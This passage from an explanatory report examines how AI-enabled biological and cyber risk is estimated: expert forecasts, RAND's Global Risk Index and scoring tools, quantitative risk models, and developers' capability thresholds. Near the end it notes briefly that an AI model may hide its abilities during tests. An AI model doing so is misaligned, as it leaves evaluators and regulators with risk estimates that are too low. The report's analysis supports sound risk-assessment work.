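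Averaging is even less suitable when experts worry about different things. Among the biosecurity specialists whom 80,000 Hours interviewed anonymously, one thought chatbots posed no threat but was concerned about biological design tools. Another expected chatbots to become capable of guiding an attacker very soon. Averaging their views would suggest moderate concern about chatbots, which neither held. The interviews date from the early years of these chatbots, so both may have changed their minds, but a regulator deciding which type of model to restrict would still need their separate arguments.

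Forecasters also seem to disagree more about risks with little historical precedent. Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* compares biorisk experts with superforecasters who took part in a 2022 forecasting tournament. For a catastrophe caused by natural pathogens, the median forecasts were 0.85 percent for the experts and 1 percent for the superforecasters. For human extinction caused by engineered pathogens, they were 1 percent and 0.01 percent. A combined median for extinction would fall between those two figures, and its position would depend mostly on how many people from each group the organisers had invited.

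### What training and published ranges can repair

A forecaster is well calibrated if events they give a 10 percent probability happen about 10 percent of the time. In calibration training, people answer questions with known answers, see how often they were right and learn to adjust their confidence. The format of survey questions can also help. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses a four-step procedure to reduce overconfidence. In this kind of procedure, experts give the lowest and highest plausible values and a best guess, then state how sure they are that the truth lies within their range.

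These methods can correct a habit of giving ranges that are too narrow, but they can't fill gaps in knowledge about attackers, and nobody can check whether skill on ordinary questions carries over to very rare events. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which reports on a workshop, describes calibration against real outcomes as a key unresolved challenge. Participants also discussed using language models to simulate experts, who are scarce and expensive. Some studies have found that simulated answers closely match human ones, but human experts disagree so much that this is weak evidence of accuracy.

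Organisers of forecasting surveys can give more weight to people who do well on questions with known answers. Parry and colleagues identified the 15 people who had best predicted the laboratory trial and related outcomes. Their median estimate of the risk in 2028 was 0.18 percent, not far from the whole group's 0.3 percent. These 15 still disagreed widely. A quarter of them put the risk at 0.01 percent or less, and another quarter put it at 0.725 percent or more.

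The whole group's estimates moved closer together after the forecasters saw the trial's results and one another's forecasts. Some of this was probably learning and some may have been conformity, but the survey cannot separate the two because people received both kinds of information. The forecasts for a repeat of the trial in 2026 show why agreement should not be treated as accuracy. The middle half of the forecasters expected between 6 and 7.5 percent of beginners with AI to succeed. In a group of 77 people, the size of the original AI group, the only result in that range is exactly five successes. Even if the true rate were 7 percent, that result would occur less than one time in five.

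Published ranges at least show a regulator how uncertain an estimate is. Righetti's baseline estimate was a 0.15 percent chance per year of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker, with a 90 percent range of 0.02 to 1.4 percent. The estimate for AI past the capability thresholds was higher, with a range of 0.15 to about 13 percent. Six specialists and five superforecasters who reviewed the work gave similar medians. Their agreement is mildly reassuring, but they were not fully independent because they were responding to Righetti's analysis.

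The two ranges overlap a great deal, but that doesn't mean crossing the thresholds might make no difference, because much of the uncertainty, such as how many people would attempt an attack, affects both estimates in the same direction. Experts may therefore know more about how much AI would multiply the risk than about the risk itself. A regulator should also ask experts for a range on that increase, especially when deciding whether to release one more model. A strict rule based only on the top of each range could give absurd results. With a limit of 1 percent, for example, Righetti's baseline would fail before AI had crossed any of the thresholds.

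## Indexes and scoring systems for biological tools

Forecasters can consider only a few broad abilities at a time, but a regulator faces more than a thousand biological AI tools and needs to know which to examine first. Indexes and scoring systems help by breaking risk into a few factors. Assessors rate each factor against written criteria, then combine the ratings into a colour, a tier or a number. Much of the result is expert judgement in a standard format, even though it looks like a measurement.

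### How the Global Risk Index works

RAND Europe and CLTR published the Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools in 2025. Zakaria (2026) describes the index's six steps in *Global Risk Index*, a presentation for RAND Europe.

The assessors first divided the field into eight categories. Four cover the design of proteins, small biological molecules, genomes and viral vectors (modified viruses that carry genes into cells, for example in gene therapy). Two cover predicting a pathogen's properties and predicting how it interacts with its host. Another covers immune modelling and vaccine design, and the last covers planning, simulating and automating experiments.

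The assessors then found 890 tools in the scientific literature, experts suggested another 196, and a targeted search added 45, for a total of 1,131. The assessors judged that 367 of these might have frontier capabilities, meaning that they might be among the most advanced of their kind. They picked 57 of those to assess closely, aiming for a variety of tasks, designs and abilities relevant to misuse.

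In the fourth step, the assessors looked at the field as a whole, including when and where developers had released their tools. The 1,131 tools came from 76 countries and the 57 finalists from 24. Most of the finalists had appeared within the previous 18 months. The assessors then rated each finalist on its misuse-relevant capability (how far its abilities could help someone cause harm) and its maturity and availability (how finished it was and how easily people could get it). They combined these ratings into a composite score.

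RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, a page about a follow-up project, gives the main results. Thirteen tools were rated Red, which indicates high concern, and 15 were rated Amber, which calls for a case-by-case follow-up assessment. The other 29 needed no immediate action. A Red rating is a non-binding recommendation, though a government could attach duties to it. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a review of British AI regulation, describes one option, which is to require risk assessments for the riskiest tools, along with safeguards such as giving unrestricted access only to researchers with relevant expertise.

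### Data and judgement in the index

| Step | What rests mainly on data | What rests mainly on judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Define categories | | which kinds of tool belong together |
| 2. Search | the tools found in publications | what counts as a biological AI tool, and which experts to ask |
| 3. Shortlist | published descriptions of the tools | which tools might be at the frontier, and which 57 give enough variety |
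| 4. Assess the landscape | release dates and countries | how much each category is likely to change |
| 5. Assess each tool | whether anyone can download it | how much its abilities would help with misuse |
| 6. Combine the ratings | | how to weigh the two ratings, and where each colour begins |

The number of models a search finds depends on the definitions used. Epoch AI's survey found 1,196 models released since September 2024 alone, while *Biological AI models* (2026), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, draws on a dataset of 480. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* gives the index's total as 1,107, a small discrepancy that does not affect the ratings.

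The choice of the 57 finalists matters more. Thirteen out of 57 is 23 percent, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* correctly describes this as a share of the highest-performing tools. The figure should not be applied to all 1,131 tools, which would give about 260 dangerous ones, or even to the 367 on the shortlist. A set chosen for variety contains more of the rare kinds of tool than a random sample would, and these may be more or less worrying than the common ones. The 310 shortlisted tools that the assessors did not examine closely have no rating and may or may not be dangerous.

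RAND's page explains each colour by the level of concern and the follow-up it warrants, but does not give the scores at which each colour begins. The assessors could not have derived those scores from a record of harm. Peppin and colleagues reported in December 2024 that there was no known case of a biological AI tool being misused to cause real-world harm. The line between Amber and Red must therefore reflect a judgement about how much combined capability and availability warrants action.

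Including availability makes sense for tools already in circulation. Eight of the 13 Red tools were fully open source, so anyone can get them. The index showed no correlation between misuse-relevant capability and accessibility, which suggests that developers were not keeping the more worrying tools private. With 57 tools, however, a correlation has to reach about 0.26 to be statistically significant, so a weak tendency to keep such tools private could have gone undetected.

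Availability is hard to score for an unreleased tool because the developer is still deciding how available to make it. A very capable tool on a private server might get a low risk rating because few people can use it, and its developer could then cite that rating as a reason to publish it. A reviewer can avoid this by rating the tool as if the developer had already released it as proposed.

### An observatory and a calculator

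An index of this kind goes out of date quickly. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that almost as many of the tools came out in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined. RAND describes existing assessments as mostly static and is developing the Risk Index Observatory to keep the ratings current.

RAND eventually wants automated web searches to detect new tools in near real time. A specialised language model will read the tools' technical descriptions and help screen them first, and experts will then review those that seem most important. The public will see summaries and charts, while trusted government users will get the detailed assessments.

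Automated screening saves the experts time but can discard tools they should review. Suppose 1,000 tools appear in a year and 50 of them deserve expert attention. The software passes 200 to the experts, including 45 of the 50. This saves 800 reviews but misses five tools. RAND could look for such mistakes by having experts check some of the discarded tools, but a random check of 100 of the 800 would miss all five about half the time. The software also uses developers' descriptions of their tools, and a developer may not have noticed, or may prefer not to mention, an ability that would worry a biosecurity specialist.

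Faster updates won't help with tools that fit none of the eight categories. Zakaria warns that rigid classifications fail to capture abilities that combine in new ways. An observatory that lists tools one at a time would also need to list important combinations.

If the Observatory works, it could support the if-then rules that Berke, who is also on its team, proposed with colleagues. It could alert officials when the "if" condition of a rule had been met, provided that the Observatory and the rule defined the capability in the same way.

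The second part of the project is a calculator that, unlike a literature-based assessment, can inform a developer's decision about release. The developer will enter a model's characteristics and the planned form of release, and the calculator will return a risk rating and point to voluntary safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey of 375 biological AI tools in which only 3 percent had any safeguards.

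RAND says that the calculator will produce a "calibrated self-assessment of risk" and will not serve as a safety certificate. Without attacks to compare it with, it can be calibrated only against other ratings, such as those of RAND's own experts. It will also depend on honest answers. Developers can use it to compare forms of release and choose a safer one, but they could also reword the model's description until the rating falls, without reducing the risk. That matters little while the result is private advice. If a funder or regulator began to demand a low rating, someone other than the developer would have to check the entries.

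### RAND's score for AI-assisted changes

While the index rates whole tools, *Developing a Risk-Scoring Tool for Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Design*, published in February 2026 by Adeline Williams and co-authors at RAND, rates the use of AI to change selected capabilities of viruses. One score covers how severe the change would be, and another covers the skill needed to make it and how AI affects that requirement. The two combine into a single risk score, so a severe change scores higher if AI enables less skilled people to make it.

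The severity score corresponds to Sandbrink's ceiling of harm, and the skill score to the barriers that keep people from reaching it.

A regulator who wanted to rate a tool with this system would first have to combine the scores for individual changes into one score for the tool. Suppose a tool can help with ten kinds of change, and nine score 2 while one scores 20. The average is 3.8 and the maximum is 20. The maximum is the better choice because a developer could lower an average by adding harmless functions, but it is only reliable if reviewers have thought of the worst use.

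Williams and co-authors do not set cut-offs, but they say that the score might need "empirically derived or consensus-driven score thresholds" before regulators could use it. A score can rank cases without a cut-off, which helps a reviewer who cannot review every case. To decide which cases need action, a regulator needs something besides the score, either evidence about what happens at different scores or agreement about how much risk is too much.

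### What a cut-off from data would require

To derive a cut-off from data, researchers would need cases with a known score and a known outcome. Because there are no attacks to study, the outcome would have to be a proxy, such as whether AI lets people with a certain level of training finish harmless stand-in tasks that they could not finish without it.

Suppose researchers score 40 harmless projects and then run trials. In ten of the projects, graduates succeed with AI and fail without it. A cut-off of 12 flags nine of those ten, along with 12 of the other 30. A cut-off of 16 flags seven of the ten and four of the 30. Raising the cut-off from 12 to 16 avoids eight needless reviews but misses two more of the ten projects, so the lower cut-off is better if a miss is more than four times as bad as a needless review. Someone would have to choose that ratio, because it can't be determined from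 the trials. With only ten such projects, the difference between nine and seven could also be due to chance.

Trials like these would test only the skill score. No responsible experiment could measure how severely a change to a virus would affect the public, so the severity score would still depend on what scientists know about existing diseases and on expert opinion. An "empirical" cut-off for the combined score would therefore be based on trials for at most one of its two components.

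### What a cut-off from consensus would require

To set a cut-off by consensus, organisers would write descriptions of cases across the whole range of scores and ask a panel which ones should go to review. They could run this as a Delphi study. The panel should not see the scores, because its members might simply agree with them.

Suppose that ten or more of the 12 members want a review for every case scoring above 15, at most two want one for any case below 8, and the panel is split on cases in between. The organisers could set two cut-offs, with automatic review above 15 and case-by-case decisions from 8 to 15. A single compromise cut-off, such as 12, would hide the disagreement. The middle range would have roughly the same role as Amber in the Global Risk Index. It might be wide, given that Greene and colleagues found that pairs of experts agreed on only about 60 percent of measures for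 the same project.

RAND has some experience with this method, since Williams also worked on its 2025 Delphi study of AI-enabled pathogen design. A panel would cost much less than 40 trials and could consider severity as well as skill. But its cut-off would depend on what the members were willing to accept, and they might change their minds if trials later showed that AI helped much more or less than they had assumed.

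Before trying either method, researchers should check that different assessors give the same case similar scores. If one assessor gives a case 11 and another gives it 17, whether the case exceeds a cut-off of 14 depends on who scored it, however carefully researchers derived the cut-off.

### Tiers that depend on context

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares of the University of Texas at Austin, proposed a looser scheme in September 2026. It sorts ten capabilities into tiers by considering together how relevant each is to misuse, how accessible it is, and how serious the consequences could be. Four capabilities are High, one is between Moderate and High, three are Moderate, and two, including data analysis, are Low. Much of the High tier consists of abilities that could undermine existing safeguards or reduce human oversight, such as AI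 agents that run automated laboratories.

Chan and colleagues say that a capability's tier depends on the context in which it is used. Protein design is Moderate when considered alone, but its tier rises if the user also has access to DNA synthesis, works inside a trusted institution or lets an AI system carry out the work autonomously. For each capability, the scheme lists a control point where a safeguard would do the most good, such as a laboratory's approval process or the terms of access to a model. This helps identify who can control what happens in a laboratory, since a tool's developer may be unable to do so.

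| | Global Risk Index | RAND's risk score | Chan and colleagues' tiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it rates | existing tools | AI-assisted changes to viruses | kinds of capability |
| Factors | misuse-relevant capability; maturity and availability | severity; skill needed and AI's effect on it | capability, accessibility and consequence |
| Result | Red, Amber or no immediate action | a single score | a tier from Low to High |
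| Cut-offs | chosen by the assessors | left open | no numbers, and tiers move with context |

The index includes one part of the context, availability, and RAND's score includes another, the user's skill. Chan and colleagues include more of the context, which is probably closer to how risk works but makes their tiers harder to use as thresholds. They rate altering what proteins do as High and designing proteins as Moderate, but the same software might do both, so two reviewers could put it in different tiers without either making a mistake. Chan and colleagues describe the tiers as a heuristic for coordination, not a validated scoring system.

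A developer also cannot know the context of every future use. A workable rule would be to assign the highest tier that the planned release makes possible. If anyone can download the model, reviewers would assume that some users will connect it to an agent and have access to a laboratory. Reviewers could assume less if only approved researchers can use the model through a monitored service. Because the rule would be strict on open release, academic developers might object that it treats nearly everything they publish as high risk. Reviewers could limit this effect by counting only combinations that would substantially increase the danger.

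### The trouble with combining ranks

Risk analysts commonly object to scores of this kind because ranks from 1 to 5 show the order of risks but not how far apart they are. A 4 need not be twice as bad as a 2, so arithmetic on ranks can put risks in the wrong order, as the invented hazards below show. Each step up in rank multiplies severity or likelihood by ten. Severity runs from 10 deaths at rank 1 to 100,000 at rank 5, and likelihood runs from one in 100,000 a year at rank 1 to one in ten at rank 5.

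| Hazard | Severity rank | Likelihood rank | Ranks multiplied | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 8 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 9 | 1 |
| D | 2 | 4 | 8 | 1 |
| E | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| F | 3 | 2 | 6 | 0.1 |

The first five hazards have the same expected deaths, yet their scores range from 5 to 9. Hazard F has a tenth of A's expected deaths but scores higher. A cut-off of 6 would send F to review and let A through, although A is the one that could kill 100,000 people. Multiplying scores ranks hazards especially poorly when the worst outcomes are also the least likely, as they are from A to E. Biology may follow the same pattern if the most severe changes also demand the most skill.

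Adding the ranks would fix this example, giving 6 for each of the first five hazards and 5 for F. This works only because every step on both scales is a factor of ten, and nobody can show that the steps on a scale of biological severity or skill are equal. Ranks also lose detail, since two hazards with identical ranks on both scales can differ almost a hundredfold in expected deaths if each rank covers a tenfold range.

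Defenders of rank scores can reply that they use the scores to decide what to look at first, not to estimate risk. The likely alternative is unaided judgement, which is harder to criticise, but that does not make it more accurate. With a written score, another expert can see why a case ranked high and dispute the severity rating while accepting the rest. These arguments are good support for using scores to make a shortlist, but weak support for a hard cut-off that could block a release, because a case just below the line may be riskier than one just above it.

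A regulator can avoid arithmetic by having a panel decide directly which combinations of ranks require review, since two five-rank scales give only 25 combinations. The panel could then send severity 5 with likelihood 1 to review, even though their product is only 5. If the regulator prefers a formula, it can calculate the scores in two or three reasonable ways and refer a case to specialists when the result depends on the method. Chan and colleagues' tiers involve no arithmetic, but assessors still combine the factors in their heads, which is harder to check.

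### Ratings that outsiders cannot check

The Global Risk Index does not name the 57 tools in its final selection, so an outside biologist cannot look up a tool rated Red, read its documentation and argue that it should have been Amber. Readers also cannot easily tell whether the assessors left out an important tool.

Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues ran into this problem at a hackathon while working on *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* (2026). They wanted to find out which American and British rules applied to protein engineering tools, the category most often flagged for immediate action in the index. Without the names, they had to build a substitute list from Epoch AI's data. Of 361 protein engineering models, they could assign 103 to a country, including 42 to the United States and 11 to Britain. Some influential protein models were missing because Epoch AI had classed them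 as general-purpose or left them out. The substitute list may therefore differ a good deal from the real one, and the team could not measure by how much.

Even so, Manlangit and colleagues defend the secrecy, which they take to be a deliberate precaution, since a public list of the most dangerous tools and the gaps in the rules could help people misuse them. They named no tools in their own assessment and withheld the data files that linked tools to risks. The precaution is reasonable because most of the Red tools are free to download and nobody can withdraw them. But it also means that a university hosting one of these tools cannot learn from the public results that it should take more care.

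RAND and CLTR could disclose their method without naming the tools. They could have two teams rate the tools separately and publish how often the teams agreed. Two teams assigning the colour ratings at random, in the index's proportions, would agree on 38 percent of the tools, so 45 percent agreement would be poor and 85 percent impressive. RAND and CLTR could also publish full ratings of fictional tools, so that outsiders could criticise the reasoning without learning anything about a real tool. Finally, they could tell developers privately how their own tools were rated and let them contest the ratings.

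The Observatory's plan to show detailed assessments to trusted governments would allow some outside checking. But officials may lack the time or expertise to redo the ratings, and a government that already wants to restrict a tool has little reason to question a Red rating. A few vetted academics with the same access, including some who build these tools, would be more likely to find mistakes.

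## Risk models that combine test results with expert estimates

A risk model estimates quantities on which a regulator might set a limit, such as deaths or the probability of an epidemic. An index can rank tools, but its scores have no units, so a regulator cannot compare them with such a limit. To build a risk model, analysts break a possible harm into parts, estimate each part from data or expert judgment, and multiply the estimates. Koessler and colleagues wanted companies to do this before choosing a capability threshold. Researchers have now tried it for both cyberattacks and biology, and have got much further with cyberattacks.

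### Expected harm and AI's share of it

Anterola and colleagues calculate the expected harm from one kind of attack as

E = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts per year, P is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h is the average harm from a success. AI's contribution is the difference between expected harm with AI and a baseline without it, added up over every kind of attack.

As a simple example, suppose criminals attempt a certain online fraud 10,000 times a year, 2 percent of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $5,000. The expected harm is $1 million a year. If AI raises the number of attempts to 15,000 and the success rate to 3 percent, expected harm rises by $1.25 million to $2.25 million. The higher success rate alone would have added $500,000. A developer who tested only how much AI improves each attempt would therefore miss more than half of the increase.

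In this formula, the lower barriers Sandbrink describes increase the number of attempts and their chance of success, while the higher ceiling increases the harm from each success. Anterola and colleagues also multiply the harm by a factor for how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for a service open to the public and lower if only approved customers have access. It can exceed 1 for a model that anyone can download, because users can copy it and remove its safeguards. Most of the leading biological AI tools would be in the downloadable group.

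Expected harm is an average, which can be hard to picture for rare events. A one in 1,000 yearly chance of an epidemic that kills a million people comes to 1,000 expected deaths a year, although in nearly every year nobody would die.

### Six steps from scenarios to an estimate

Malcolm Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, an AI governance and risk modelling organisation, explain how to fill in such a formula in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. They designed the method for general-purpose models but have tested it in depth only on cyberattacks.

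| Step | What comes from data | What comes from judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose scenarios | records of past incidents | which scenarios can represent the rest |
| 2. Divide each scenario into quantities | | how finely to divide it |
| 3. Estimate the baseline without AI | historical rates, incident reports and case studies | estimates where records are missing, and experts' corrections |
| 4. Choose tests of AI's abilities | the scores of existing models | which test is relevant to which quantity |
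| 5. Estimate how AI changes each quantity | the test's tasks, as reference points | the size of the change at each level of ability |
| 6. Combine the quantities | | how the quantities depend on one another |

Even the first step involves a lot of judgement. In cybersecurity, the possible attackers, targets and methods gave 560 combinations, so Murray and colleagues had to pick a few that seemed common, plausible and sensitive to AI. They tested the third step by asking a cybersecurity expert to review 12 baseline probabilities, three of which they had secretly falsified. The expert objected to all three, which is encouraging, but this was one expert in a field with plenty of records.

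The fifth step converts test results into risk. Experts imagine a model that can solve test tasks up to a certain difficulty and estimate, for example, how often a criminal group using it would succeed. They might answer 20 percent for a model that can solve only the easy tasks, 30 percent for one that can also solve the medium ones, and 45 percent for one that can solve them all. With about five such answers, analysts can draw a curve relating test scores to success rates and use it for later models without asking the experts again. A panel can need up to a month of part-time work to prepare one risk model this way.

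A curve is useful only until models score near the top of the test. The companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), describes a Delphi study in which nine cybersecurity experts made these estimates for one scenario. The study's main tests included Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. Seven months later, Anterola and colleagues rejected Cybench because leading models were scoring about 93 percent.

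Murray and colleagues use Monte Carlo simulation for the final step. A computer randomly picks a value for each quantity from the range the experts consider plausible, calculates the harm, and repeats this many times. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the final estimate is.

Uncertainty grows quickly when a model multiplies estimates. Suppose experts are 90 percent sure that each of three estimates is within a factor of ten of the truth. If the errors are unrelated, the 90 percent range for the product runs from roughly one fifty-fourth of the best estimate to 54 times the best estimate. If all three errors always go in the same direction, the range widens to a factor of 1,000 either way.

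Analysts therefore need to know which quantities tend to change together, and a model with ten quantities has 45 pairs to consider. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* reports that most current models treat the quantities as independent, although AI's abilities often improve together. Murray and colleagues acknowledge, for example, that their model leaves out the possibility that more people might attempt an attack if AI made it more likely to succeed.

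### A provisional minimum for cyberattacks

Anterola and colleagues used this method to look for a minimum threshold that all the leading AI companies could share. For cyberattacks, they had incident data and a test of a whole operation, in which an AI agent must complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. No model released before 2026 had completed the attack. GPT-5.5 then completed it in two of ten attempts, and Claude Mythos Preview in six of ten.

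One proposal would require stronger safeguards once a model's completion rate is distinguishable from zero. Testers would fix the number of attempts and the computing budget beforehand, since models do better with a larger budget. The lower end of the confidence interval would have to be above zero, which is meant to prevent one lucky run from triggering the safeguards. But with the proposed type of interval, a single success is enough to put the lower end above zero, so the condition doesn't prevent this.

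A single success is still a reasonable trigger, because it proves that the model can do the task. The greater danger is missing a capable model. A model that succeeds in 5 percent of attempts has about a 60 percent chance of failing all of them in a test of ten attempts, but only about an 8 percent chance in a test of 50. A shared minimum should therefore be many more than ten attempts.

This threshold depends only on the test, so it would stand even if the estimates of harm changed. The risk model is more useful for comparing forms of release. Anterola and colleagues estimate that a model as capable as Mythos Preview, if available to the public, could add about $68 billion a year to the roughly $500 billion that cybercrime already costs. Nearly three-quarters of the increase comes from common crimes such as phishing, and the estimate does not account for how far defenders could use AI to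 stop them. If defenders prevented all of that share of the increase, about $18 billion would remain.

Many of the inputs are illustrative guesses, including how much each restriction on access would reduce the harm. Anterola and colleagues therefore make a strong claim only about public release. The expected harm from public release stays above their reference level of $1 billion a year even if existing cybercrime costs only $100 billion, the bottom of the plausible range. Whether restricting access to approved customers would be enough depends on which guesses are right.

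### Why biology has only a specification

Applying the same method to biology did not produce a usable minimum. Anterola and colleagues looked for a test that the best models had not yet mastered, that the field accepted, and that covered everything between a plan and actual harm, but found none. Models still had room to improve on the Virology Capabilities Test, and several developers use it, but it covers only part of that range. OpenAI acknowledges that models have mastered an older set of written questions. Anthropic's trials with experts come closest to full coverage, but they are not standardised and outsiders cannot repeat them.

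Expert estimates could fill some of the gaps, and several organisations have asked biosecurity specialists for them. Anterola and colleagues found no published exercise that estimated every part of the risk separately, used an explicit baseline without AI and followed a method accepted by several companies. Without such estimates, they could not calculate expected deaths.

They offer a "target specification" instead, which describes how a threshold would work once the estimates exist. Analysts would simulate the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it. A model would cross the threshold if more than 10% of the simulations gave a ratio above a level set in advance, such as Anthropic's cut-off of 2.

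Under this rule, uncertainty alone can trigger safeguards. Suppose the best estimate of the ratio is 1.2, with a 90 percent range from 0.4 to 3.6. The 90th percentile is then about 2.8, and the model crosses the threshold. If better evidence narrowed the range to between 0.8 and 1.8 without changing the best estimate, the 90th percentile would fall to about 1.6 and the model would pass. Developers would therefore have a reason to pay for good evidence, but also to prefer overconfident experts, so someone other than the developers should choose the panel.

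A European project may supply some of the missing estimates. In February 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI announced in *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) that the European Commission's AI Office had chosen it to lead a three-year project on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from AI. SaferAI and SecureBio are partners, and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) is a subcontractor. They plan to produce risk models, scenarios and thresholds in workshops with the AI Office, but do not appear to have published any yet. Since the project supports the office's work on general-purpose models, it may not cover specialised biological tools.

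### From a test result to expected deaths

In the 2025 GovAI report on bioterrorism, Righetti acknowledged that the evidence was thin but still estimated the risk, to help officials decide when a test result should worry them. Righetti used interviews and case histories to describe the threat in detail, and a six-quantity model to show how uncertain the overall risk was and where experts disagreed. Earlier writers on terrorism had recommended a similar mixture because attacks are too rare to assess with statistics alone.

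The main scenario assumes two test results. In a randomised trial, AI raises the share of science graduates who can complete a demanding laboratory procedure by ten percentage points. In a separate exercise, judges appointed by national security officials rate AI-assisted plans satisfactory. Righetti estimated that the number of people able to carry out an attack would then rise about tenfold, but that the yearly probability of an epidemic would rise only about sevenfold, because most of the additional people belonged to groups that seemed less likely to attempt one.

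Some of the inputs could not come from any trial. For example, Righetti doubled the share of graduates who would attempt an attack, reasoning that a better chance of success might attract more people. This is an explicit guess, and anyone who rejects it can change it in an online version of the model. It has a large effect on the results. In simulations, expected deaths stayed below 10,000 a year when only graduates' capability increased, and below 33,000 when only their willingness increased. When both increased, expected deaths exceeded 100,000.

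A second scenario adds AI that helps to identify more dangerous viruses. This raises the yearly probability of an epidemic only from about 1.05 to 1.3 percent, but expected deaths rise from 14,000 to 52,000 because Righetti assumed that each epidemic would be about four times as deadly. That assumption represents Sandbrink's higher ceiling. An expert panel's opinion would be the evidence that this threshold had been crossed, so both the test and the model would rely on judgement.

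Righetti compared these results with other risks to judge whether they were alarming. The 12,000 additional deaths in the first scenario would cost about $100 billion a year at $8.75 million per life, a standard figure in American government analysis. That total is comparable to what OpenAI calls severe harm. Righetti also placed the scenarios on the British government's chart of national risks, and concluded that AI with these abilities would justify specific safeguards but not an overreaction, because natural epidemics and other health problems also need attention.

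The reviewers' estimates agree with Righetti's more closely on the overall size of the risk than on how much AI adds to it. In the first scenario, AI raises Righetti's estimate of expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year, and raises the median estimate of the six specialist reviewers from 5,000 to 7,000. The totals with AI differ by a factor of two, but the increases, 12,000 and 2,000, differ by a factor of six. Subtracting one median from another is a rough method, and six people are a small group, but a threshold for AI depends on the size of that increase.

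### Explicit numbers and false precision

Critics worry that risk models make guesses look like measurements. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* reports that participants in a workshop of 22 experts doubted whether complicated models were worthwhile when data were poor, since extra detail could give "a false sense of accuracy". Righetti's tables, for example, give one range as 0.15 to 12.75 percent, when "somewhere between one in 1,000 and one in ten" would convey nearly as much.

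Murray and colleagues argue that numerical predictions are easier to prove wrong than verbal ones. If a model predicts that AI will increase damage tenfold and the damage does not rise, analysts know that they should review the model. A prediction that AI will "significantly" increase damage is consistent with almost any outcome. The argument is good when applied to cybercrime, which has yearly records, but weaker in biology, where even a decade without an epidemic would barely help to distinguish between Righetti's estimates with and without AI.

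Researchers can still check parts of a biological risk model. Murray and colleagues suggest publishing predictions for uplift trials before the results are known. In the Active Site trial, most forecasts of how many beginners would succeed were far too high. A risk model that had used those forecasts would have needed correcting, and everyone could have seen which number to change.

Risk models can also underestimate the total risk, which people tend to overlook when they accuse the models of false precision. Workshop participants noted that analysts can model only some of the possible scenarios, so the result may be a lower bound. Righetti, for example, considered only individuals and very small groups trying to cause epidemics. If a government compared that estimate with a limit on all biological risk from AI, the AI would look safer than it was. If an AI model hides its abilities during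 tests, or testers fail to bring them out, every estimate based on those tests will be too low.

Estimates can also be too low because they give too little weight to very large disasters. Murray and colleagues advise modelling such disasters separately because their own method probably underweights them. Most of the sources that Righetti compared put the average death toll of an epidemic between 1 and 4.5 million. Excluding epidemics that kill more than 100 million people lowers these averages to between 0.4 and 1.1 million. Righetti's main figures for expected deaths are also medians of the simulations, whereas expected harm is a mean. If the results follow a log-normal distribution, a common assumption for quantities that vary over several orders of magnitude, the means would be about four times as high.

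Even without real attacks to compare a model with, analysts can make it more trustworthy. They can vary each input to see which ones change the result, or build several models with different structures and check whether they agree. Agreement is only modest evidence, because all the models may share a mistake. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* describes using language models in place of human experts as circular, because the systems making the estimates would be the same kind as those being assessed.

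A panel that calls a tool's risk "significant" without giving numbers must still have assumed something about how many people would misuse it, but outsiders cannot see that assumption. Righetti points out that two analysts, Bunn and Mueller, used similar models of nuclear terrorism and reached vastly different conclusions. Their models did not settle the disagreement, but readers could at least compare the inputs.

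The charge of false precision is strongest when a regulator treats one number as a cut-off. Righetti's estimate for the first scenario ranges from 0.15 to about 13 percent, so it could support a decision if the limit were 0.1 percent or 20 percent, but not if the limit were 1 percent, which falls inside that range.

Comparing safeguards requires less precision. If one safeguard halves the chance that an attempt succeeds and another reduces it by a fifth, the first prevents more harm, whether there are ten attempts a year or one in a century. This holds as long as neither safeguard changes the number of attempts or the harm from each success. Analysts would still need evidence for the size of each reduction, and they could look for it in trials.

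## How developers use thresholds in release decisions

A company has to decide whether and how to release a finished model long before anyone can estimate its risk to within a factor of ten. The largest AI companies have published policies that list the abilities they watch for and the safeguards they will apply. Many biological AI tools come from university groups, most of which have no such policy.

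### What the companies' thresholds cover

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective 8 July, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the first if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree, make and use known kinds of weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. The second covers new weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model crosses it if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist. According to the footnotes, such a team might have millions of dollars and recent graduates of top doctoral programmes, and there might be hundreds of such specialists.

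Google DeepMind works under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which Google updated in April. A model reaches the critical level if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to add to expected harm "at severe scale". The update added a lower "tracked" level for models that create a material risk of attacks causing significant but not severe harm. Flynn, King and Dragan's *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), which Google revised when it added this level, says the purpose is to spot less extreme risks sooner.

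OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025) has a High level and a Critical level. The table leaves out the Critical level, which has stricter consequences.

| Threshold | Who receives the help | Compared with what | What the company plans to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | people with basic technical backgrounds | not stated | maintain or improve its current protections |
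| Anthropic, new weapons | a well-resourced, highly trained team | the best AI models of 2023 | apply protections at least as strong to more kinds of use |
| Google, tracked level | people with low to medium resources | a world without generative AI | add safeguards and review the remaining risk before release |
| Google, critical level | people with low to medium resources | a world without generative AI | do the same, write a safety case and secure the weights more strongly |
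| OpenAI, High | novices with a basic relevant background | tools available in 2021 | withhold the model until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk |

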